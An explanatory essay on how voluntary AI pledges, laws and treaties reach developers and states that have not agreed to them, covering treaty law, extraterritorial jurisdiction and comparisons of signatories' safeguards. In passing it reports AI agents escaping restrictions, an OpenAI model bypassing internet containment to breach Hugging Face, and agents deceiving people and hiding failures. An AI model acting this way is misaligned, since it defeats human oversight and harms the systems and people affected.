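# How binding AI rules and treaties reach developers and states that have not signed up

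## How rules reach a developer who has not agreed to them

Since 2023, governments, international bodies and AI companies have written many rules for developers of advanced AI models. Some are voluntary frameworks (pledges, accords and codes), which apply only to those who sign them. Others are binding regimes (laws and treaties), which create legal duties for everyone within their scope. A common complaint about both is that the developers who most need rules will stay outside them. How valid this complaint is depends on who is outside which rules, because a company that has not signed a code is in a very different position from a state that has not joined a treaty.

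A company that has not signed a pledge or code has no obligations under it, but it must still obey the laws of any country with authority over it, and those laws don't require its consent. If a law imposes much the same duties as the document the company declined to sign, the company may have to meet them anyway. This can happen with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots), because the EU AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code.

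States have no legislature above them, so a treaty binds a state only if the state consents. Lawyers call a state a party once it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. Every other state is a non-party or, in the older phrase, a "third State". A company consents to a code by signing it, but a state that signs a treaty usually consents to be bound only later, through the formal act of ratification. A state can therefore be both a signatory and a non-party, sometimes for decades.

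Companies seldom appear in treaties as bearers of duties at all. In human rights law, as *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) explains, formal obligations fall primarily on states, and they include a duty to make sure that private actors within a state's control or influence respect the same rights. A few treaties do place duties on individuals, the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court among them. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), which compares international instruments on AI, likewise describes most international law as addressed to governments and not to technology companies. (The EU is the large exception, a body created by treaty whose regulations bind companies directly.)

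Usually, states agree on a treaty, each party passes a law to carry it out, and that law binds the companies in its scope whether or not they consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, follows this pattern and would require each party to prohibit and prevent such development within its own borders and jurisdiction. But a treaty may not lead to a national law that binds companies. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, leaves its parties a choice over the private sector, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. And if a party's parliament never passes the law it promised, the party is in breach and can't use its internal law as an excuse, but the company has usually broken no rule.

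### States outside a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, itself a treaty, sets out the rules for states outside a treaty. States adopted it in 1969, and 119 had ratified it by May 2026. The United States has not ratified it but accepts parts of it as a statement of customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states consistently do because they believe they are obliged to.

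Under the general rule in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. A legal commentary on the Convention, *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, bases the rule on the sovereignty and independence of states but adds that it is not absolute. If forty states banned AI training runs above a certain size and wrote into the treaty that "no state" may conduct one, the general rule means that the ban would not bind a forty-first state that had not consented to it.

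Article 35 allows an exception if the parties intend the provision to create an obligation for the outsider and the outsider expressly accepts it in writing. Silence or a supportive speech at a summit is not enough. Rights are easier to confer, because under Article 36 the law presumes that an outsider assents to a benefit until it indicates otherwise. Once an outsider has accepted a duty, Article 37 requires the consent of both sides to change or revoke it, unless they agreed otherwise. The parties also cannot use military force to make an outsider sign, because under Article 52 a treaty is void if it was procured by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter.

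These articles don't stop the parties from treating non-parties worse than they treat each other, though trade law might. The forty parties could, for example, agree not to sell advanced chips to non-parties. That would impose no legal duty on the forty-first state but would give it a reason to join. Some of the best-known arms control and environmental treaties work partly this way.

Article 18 obliges a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty is much weaker than a duty to comply with the treaty, and the state can end it by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. If a signatory of the imaginary ban began an oversized training run the month before it was due to ratify, I doubt that lawyers would agree on whether that one run defeated the ban's purpose.

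In 1969 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that West Germany was not bound by the equidistance rule in a 1958 convention it had signed but never ratified. Denmark and the Netherlands, which had ratified the convention, wanted to use the rule to divide the North Sea seabed with West Germany. They argued that Germany had accepted it through its conduct and public statements. The judges replied that only a very definite and very consistent course of conduct could have that effect, and asked why Germany had not simply ratified the convention if it really wished to be bound. They allowed a narrow exception if Germany had clearly accepted the rule and its neighbours had relied on that to their detriment, but found no evidence that this had happened.

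Denmark and the Netherlands also argued that the rule had become custom and so bound everyone. They lost on that too, but the court accepted that a treaty rule can become custom and bind states that never joined the treaty, which Article 38 does not rule out. The most recent major example is the court's advisory opinion of July 2025, which held that every state, including those outside the climate treaties, has a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A non-party that does not cooperate in a way equivalent to the parties has the full burden of showing that its policies meet its customary duties. The court also held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies under its jurisdiction.

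Customary law can bind an unwilling state, but only to a limited extent. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) notes that the court's opinion is not itself binding, whatever its weight as an interpretation of the law. The duties that the court found binding on all states, to take care and to cooperate, are also broad, and it said expressly that states need not conclude treaties. Anyone who wanted to use custom to bind a non-party to a numerical limit on AI training would need to show that states already observe such a limit because they think the law requires it.

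### When a state may apply its law abroad

A different body of law applies to companies. To regulate a developer in another country, a state needs jurisdiction to make rules, meaning a legal entitlement to apply its law to that person or act. International law permits this fairly broadly. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* describes the test as a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024) reports that few international lawyers dispute states' broad authority to extend their laws abroad.

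A state's authority is clearest within its own territory, where it may regulate what anyone does. Its authority over its own nationals, including companies, is nearly as secure, even when they act abroad. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, for example, forbids American firms to bribe foreign officials anywhere. Similarly, a country could hold its own AI company to a safety law even if the company trained its models in a data centre overseas.

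The effects principle, under which a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, is more contested. It developed in competition law, where a US court relied on it against foreign conduct in 1945. The EU, long a target of such claims, has since used it in antitrust cases involving Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. States choose the traditional grounds for jurisdiction that suit their policies. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020), an encyclopedia entry, warns that states disagree about exactly what the effects principle covers, and that a state's claim is not automatically lawful because the conduct fits one of the traditional grounds.

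Market access is the most important ground of jurisdiction for AI, although it doesn't appear on the traditional lists. It is best understood as a mixture of territory and effects, because the developer may be anywhere but the state sets conditions on sale or use within its borders. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. The Act can also apply where only a system's output is used in the EU. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) gives the example of a credit score generated in Lagos that a European lender relies on. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes a possible, though rather ambitious, reading in which "output" includes the output of systems that a company uses only internally. The Act would then reach a foreign developer whose in-house research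 system runs entirely outside Europe but produces results that its European staff use.

Several states can have a valid claim over the same developer, and customary law has no rule for deciding which claim takes priority. Politics often restrains these states. When the United States passed a law in 1996 to penalise foreign firms for dealing in property that Cuba had expropriated, other governments protested and passed "blocking" statutes against it, and the United States eventually suspended enforcement. Domestic courts also impose limits. American judges presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise.

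### Making a rule and enforcing it

Jurisdiction to enforce, the power to compel compliance, is much narrower than jurisdiction to make rules or try cases. In the leading case, the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas in August 1926, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and tried the French officer of the watch, and France objected. In 1927 the ICJ's predecessor found for Turkey on its president's casting vote. Kamminga considers the case peculiar but still derives the modern position from it. A state needs only a sufficient connection to events abroad to make rules about them or try cases over them, but it may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty specifically permits it.

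Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore in Turkey. If the ship had sailed home to Marseille instead, Turkey would still have been free to call his conduct a crime, but its police could not have arrested him.

A European authority would have the same difficulty collecting a fine from an AI company whose only assets are in California. *The Penal and Revenue Rules, State Law, and Federal Preemption* describes a longstanding rule that US courts do not enforce the penal laws of foreign nations or foreign judgments based on them. The uniform acts that govern recognition of foreign money judgments also exclude fines and penalties, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*. A customer who wins damages in a European court may therefore have a better chance of collecting in the United States than the regulator does.

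Orders to remove content are also hard to enforce abroad. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites lawyers in Italy and South Korea who had no leverage to make US-hosted sites take down content belonging to their countries' citizens. A state in this position has to act on what is within its borders, such as the company's local assets, its customers or the services that carry its product, or ask the company's home government for help.

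### Four test developers

Four invented developers will serve to test every pledge, law and treaty from here on. None of them has agreed to anything.

The domestic refuser is a company based in the country that makes the rule. An example under EU rules would be a laboratory outside Paris with three hundred staff and its own data centre, which has turned down the EU code and every other pledge. Under an American rule, it could be a similar laboratory in Texas. The state has jurisdiction through both territory and nationality, and its courts and police are close by, so the only thing it can lack is a law. If the country has only pledges, this developer is free to do as it likes.

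A foreign seller may offer access to its model in a country where it has no office or assets. For example, a Singapore firm might sell access to an insurer in Munich, which pays into a Singapore bank account. The EU has good grounds for applying its rules to the sale, but collecting a fine from the firm would be harder. The EU may get further by putting pressure on the insurer.

Pressure on customers has little effect on a foreign group that releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For example, a dozen researchers at an institute in Seoul might upload their model to a hosting site, charge nothing, and never learn that a student in Lisbon is using it. A regulator might persuade the site to remove the files, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

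The state developer is a government or military laboratory of a state outside the agreement. It trains models for its own defence ministry and neither sells nor publishes them. Foreign courts generally grant another state immunity for acts of this kind, so another country's national law has little effect on the laboratory. A treaty could bind the laboratory's government directly, but that government has not joined one. The remaining ways to reach the laboratory are customary international law and any limits other countries can place on the chips it still needs to buy.

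## Voluntary pledges from 2023 to 2026 and who did not sign

Pledges create no duties for the four test developers, but lawmakers have since put parts of them into statutes. People who complain that the riskiest developers stay outside the rules also often mean that those developers did not sign a pledge. The main pledges are the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.

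### The 2023 commitments to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and in July 2024 Apple became the 16th company to sign. No Chinese developer signed, nor did Elon Musk's xAI or France's Mistral.

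The companies promised to have both their own staff and outside experts "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. They would share information about dangers with each other and with governments, protect the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The promises were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

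The promises covered only some of the companies' models. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could keep releasing models at GPT-4's level without any of the promises applying. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best, so it could also apply to companies well behind the frontier.

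The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies met them. They counted only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

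The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments were a better fit for its ordinary business.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. The paper's results table instead shows an average of 23% and gives Palantir full marks on this commitment, while the introduction lists Palantir among the zeros. Companies scored best on labelling AI-generated content, at 92%, but many earned those points because they made no audio or image models.

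These scores measure what an outsider could confirm, not how many promises the companies kept. Wang and colleagues scored missing public evidence as zero, although only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have an excellent programme for catching insider theft, keep it secret for good security reasons, and score zero. Other scores were generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

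The study also has no comparison group, so the 53% can't show whether signing changed what companies did. The researchers did not score companies that had not signed, such as xAI and Mistral, on the same 30 indicators.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a new set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. This list was much more international, including Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China, as well as most of the large American developers. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025 that a UK government update had added more Chinese companies. The four additions, which brought the total to 20, were MiniMax and 01.AI of China and Magic and Nvidia of the United States. Apple, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on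 the list.

The central promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. Each company's framework has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company will keep its models below them. If the company can't keep a model below the thresholds, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

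Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the thresholds. A developer could therefore set them high enough to comply with the whole text without ever having to stop anything. Developers may also withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

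The Seoul text doesn't provide for an inspector either, but it asks companies to publish a document by a deadline, so basic compliance is easier to check than it was for the 2023 commitments. Ten months after the deadline, twelve companies had published a framework, according to the December 2025 update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

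METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the other eight signatories had done. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories had published nothing that METR counted. This tally is a year old, and some may have published since.

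Publishing a framework also requires little of a company. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve documents and found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

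President Trump and six technology executives signed the newest and shortest pledge, the Accord, on 29 September 2026. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the Accord and circulated the draft. The idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before the signing.

The Accord fits on one page, apart from the signatures, and describes four layers of "controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

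1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
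4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and oversees the repairs.

The chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Several others came to the White House that day but did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Apple did not attend, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

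Some sentences in the pact commit the six signatories to more than others. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investments for security risks, objects to the words "believe" and "should". The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, a statement the former official considers unfalsifiable. The official finds only one thing that they "will" do, which is meet regularly to set standards. But Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* also quotes the signatories as declaring that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is much closer to an ordinary promise.

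The Accord improves on the two earlier pledges by requiring an external auditor, but each company finds its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, and Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. None of the four layers involves publishing the results, so Wang and colleagues could not easily repeat their exercise for the Accord.

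The signatories may not have had to change much. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that they already followed several of the practices. She adds that existing controls don't always work, citing an OpenAI model that bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet and breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

The Accord contained no deadlines. The administration added some on 3 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Only the original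 six companies attended the December meeting, so there is no sign that anyone else had signed in the two months since September.

### Who is outside which pledge

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024–25 | Accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Attended only |
| xAI | No | Signed | Signed |
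| Cohere, IBM, Inflection | Signed | Signed | No |
| Palantir | Signed | No | Attended only |
| Adobe, Apple, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Signed | No | No |
| 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No | Signed | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No |

"Non-signatory" is a poor description of a company unless the pledge is also named. Microsoft has not signed the Accord, but it signed both earlier pledges and published the framework that the Seoul pledge required. xAI is missing from the 2023 list but appears on the other two. Zhipu signed at Seoul but had not published a framework nineteen months later.

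Alibaba and DeepSeek signed none of the three, though both signed a Chinese industry pledge in December 2024. An empty cell in the table doesn't necessarily mean that a company refused, because the lists of signatories don't show which companies had the chance to sign.

### When breaking a pledge may be illegal

None of the three pledges carries a penalty. But US consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and breaking a public promise can be deception. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a July 2023 analysis by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could enforce the White House commitments this way. US states have nearly identical powers.

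Suppose a signatory announces on its website that outside experts test all its major new models, then releases one that no outsider has tested. The FTC would compare the company's conduct with the overall impression the announcement would give a reasonable consumer, so even a careful qualification further down the page might not protect the company. The FTC has brought similar cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programmes for transferring European personal data to the United States, and against firms that claimed to follow self-regulatory principles on advertising.

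These precedents come from privacy and advertising, and most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so they offer limited guidance on how a court would treat a promise about AI safety. Vague wording is a bigger obstacle. It would be hard to prove that a company had failed to "prioritize" research or didn't really "believe" in external audits. The Accord's new deadlines are more useful to an enforcer, who can check whether a company has an external auditor on 31 December. A company without one might reply that it made its promise to the White House, not consumers, although Kelley Drye thinks a promise in a public forum can count.

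This theory does not apply to a company that promised nothing. Deception requires a statement that turns out to be false or misleading, and the Texas laboratory that has turned down every pledge has made no such statement, nor have the Singapore firm and the institute in Seoul. Liability depends on a company's statements, though, so the Texas laboratory would be as exposed as any signatory if it advertised independent testing that never took place. Microsoft likewise remains answerable for its 2023 promises even though it did not sign the Accord. An awkward consequence is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less or making its promises vaguer.

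In autumn 2026 the FTC opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links the investigation to a wave of security breaches by AI agents, including the one at Hugging Face, and not to any broken pledge.

### The case for pledges

Pledges can be made quickly. The Accord went from a dinner conversation to signature in about a week, and the first White House commitments came more than two years before California passed a law on frontier AI. Pledges are also flexible. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of the 2023 text, grant that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and use one approach across countries with different legal systems. The Seoul text explicitly lets companies change their methods as the science develops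 if they publish their reasons.

Pledges also have the advantage of not requiring jurisdiction. Britain and South Korea had no power to make a laboratory in Beijing or Abu Dhabi write a safety framework, but they could ask, and several agreed. The METR count shows that such agreements can be worth little when nobody can enforce them.

Critics worry that pledges take the place of law. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". The worry is reasonable in the Accord's case because, according to Baker Botts, the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of self-policing. The Accord is more open to legislation, stating that it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws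 or regulations" over time.

Supporters of the Seoul commitments expected law to follow. In the UK government's May 2024 announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, xAI's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks said the commitments helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

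Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and eight months later the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to do so. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of these frameworks into the EU's code of practice of July 2025, California's SB 53 of September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act of December 2025. Lawmakers might have acted without the pledges, but the pledges gave them a tested document to start from.

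The change matters most to the domestic developer that refused to sign. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it. If the Texas laboratory were in California and large enough to fall under the law, it would have to write much the same document it had declined to promise.

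## Are the developers outside the pledges the riskiest?

The answer depends on what "riskiest" means. The riskiest developers could be those with the most capable models, which could do the most harm if misused or out of control. They could also be those with the weakest safeguards, or those whose releases are hardest to undo. The common complaint that the riskiest developers are outside the pledges is mostly wrong about capability and roughly right about safeguards. Whether a developer has signed is a poor guide to whether its releases are hard to undo, because both signatories and non-signatories publish open-weight models.

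### Capability

The most capable public models come from companies that signed the pledges. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on 3 December 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta were also ahead of the Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). All four companies signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Accord.

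Some developers outside the pledges are close behind, though. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights did. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, signed none of the three pledges. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, and Amazon signed two of the pledges.

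Three months may be too low an estimate, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka points out. The estimate also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by roughly four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be the fairer guide. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses the group's own index and gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI adds that the four-month lag corresponds to a gap in scores about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

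The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months and names GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two earlier open-weight models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

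Results from individual tests of GLM-5.3 are less consistent. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes two tests. In Anthropic's, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted for fear of misuse. But in simulated multi-stage attacks run by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

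A model half a year behind the frontier can still do damage. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working one-click exploits for Firefox from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost about $1,000. The model comes from a developer inside the pledges, Zhipu (which uses the name Z.ai outside China), which signed the Seoul commitments.

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, including the OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face, also count against the complaint because they happened at signatories. The Straits Times cites a September Reuters review that found at least 20 studies in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, as agents at American companies had.

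This record has gaps. American companies run the most capable agents, so they have more opportunities for this kind of failure, and an incident at a company that publishes little might never become known. Alibaba, which has signed none of the three pledges, had an incident involving "agentic behaviors without permission", although the experts who reviewed it for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) thought the company handled it properly.

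### Safeguards

That index is also the most useful evidence on safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The scores follow the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The table shows the scores, whether each company signed the Seoul commitments, and whether it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

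| Company | Score | EU code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | 1.32 | Declined | Signed |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | No public position | Signed |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No public position | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Safety and security chapter only | Signed |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No public position | No |
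| Mistral | 0.33 | Signed | Signed |

The four companies that signed the whole EU code average 1.82, and the other five average 0.84. Signatories also average higher than non-signatories for the White House commitments (2.07 against 0.64), Seoul (1.45 against 0.67) and the Accord (1.78 against 0.64). By this measure, companies outside a pledge have weaker safeguards on average.

The averages cover only nine companies, though, and there are large exceptions. Meta refused to sign the EU code but scored four times as high as Mistral, which signed it and came last.

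The comparison is also partly circular, because the institute counts signatures toward its scores. Signing the EU code and signing the Seoul commitments are two of the ten indicators for information sharing. In the safety frameworks area, companies that had not published a framework got a little credit for having signed a pledge. But each area makes up only a sixth of the overall score. Even if signing had raised a company's grade by a full point in both areas, which seems far too generous, its overall score would have risen by only 0.33, compared with the gap of 0.98 between signatories and non-signatories of the EU code.

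Another way to avoid the problem is to look only at the area the institute calls current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and real incidents, but not signatures. If the letter grades are converted to points, full signatories of the EU code still score higher, averaging about 1.7 against about 1.0 for the rest. The gap almost disappears for the Seoul commitments, where signatories average 1.3 and non-signatories 1.2, although that comparison includes only two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

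A low score can also mean that a company says little about itself. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public documents and a survey, and concedes that it can't easily tell poor safeguards from poor transparency. The five companies that answered the survey are the five with the highest scores. This uncertainty matters most for the Chinese developers, which are subject to binding rules at home and may therefore have less reason to publish voluntary policies.

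Mistral raised a different objection in Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, saying that the institute's approach penalises open models, which businesses can equip with the safety controls they need. Axios also notes that several of the graders are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns might explain why no company scored above a C+, but it's less obvious why they would lead the graders to rank Meta above Mistral.

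None of these measurements covers state developers. Military laboratories don't answer surveys or submit their models to public benchmarks, so nobody outside can say whether their safeguards are better or worse than Anthropic's. The measurements therefore can't show whether the riskiest developer is a government.

### Releases that nobody can undo

A company that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. Such an order would have had much less effect on an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. (Closed models keep this advantage only as long as nobody steals their weights.)

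Safeguards are also harder to maintain on an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that developers can't enforce restrictions on how the weights are used once people have downloaded them. It also reports that, in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses.

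The newer model, GLM-5.3, seems little better. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards but did not work on safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, so their comparison calls for some caution. However, Irregular's tests also suggest weak safeguards, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks. Zhipu had delayed the model's release by two weeks for extra safety testing.

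Signing a pledge is a poor guide to whether a company publishes its model weights. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have signed none of the three pledges, publish theirs, but so do the Seoul signatories Zhipu, Mistral and Amazon. None of the three pledges forbids publishing weights, and under the Seoul pledge each company sets its own thresholds for holding a model back.

There are also good reasons to publish weights. Open-weight models are much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's hacking abilities can also help people secure their systems. Mistral argues that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else. Even if these benefits make a release worth the risk, they don't make it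 any easier to reverse.

### Why careful companies sign first

Companies that are already careful may find it easier to sign pledges, so the link between signing and safeguards does not necessarily mean that pledges improve safeguards.

Suppose a company gains R in reputation by signing a pledge. Meeting the pledge would cost it g, which is larger the further the company is from what the pledge requires. The chance that anyone will hold the company to its promise is p. The company signs if R is greater than p times g, its expected cost. The table shows what happens to three companies when R is 10.

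| Cost of meeting the pledge (g) | Strict pledge (p = 0.8) | Toothless pledge (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Expected cost 4, signs | Expected cost 0.25, signs |
| 20 | Expected cost 16, stays out | Expected cost 1, signs |
| 100 | Expected cost 80, stays out | Expected cost 5, signs |

The complaint is correct about the strict pledge, which attracts only the company with the least to fix. The toothless pledge attracts all three companies but changes little. Meeting it in full would cost them 125 in total, but they can expect to spend only 6.25. The strict pledge also changes little, with an expected cost of 4 for its single signatory.

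Adjusting p doesn't help much. A company signs only if it expects to spend 10 or less, so no pledge can raise any company's expected spending above 10, even for the one that needs to spend 100. The three companies' combined expected spending peaks at about 12.5, a tenth of the full cost, when p is just under 0.1 or just under 0.5. A law enforced as firmly as the strict pledge would raise expected spending to 100, because the companies couldn't decline it.

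A government that prefers pledges could try to raise R instead. It might buy AI services only from signatories, or make it easier for them to show they comply with a law, as the EU does with its code. If R rose from 10 to 90, all three companies would sign the strict pledge.

In the model, every company gains the same from signing, which is unlikely. A company with a bad reputation may have the most to gain, and if nobody enforces the pledge, it can get that benefit while doing almost nothing in return. An unenforced pledge could therefore attract the worst companies and leave better ones outside.

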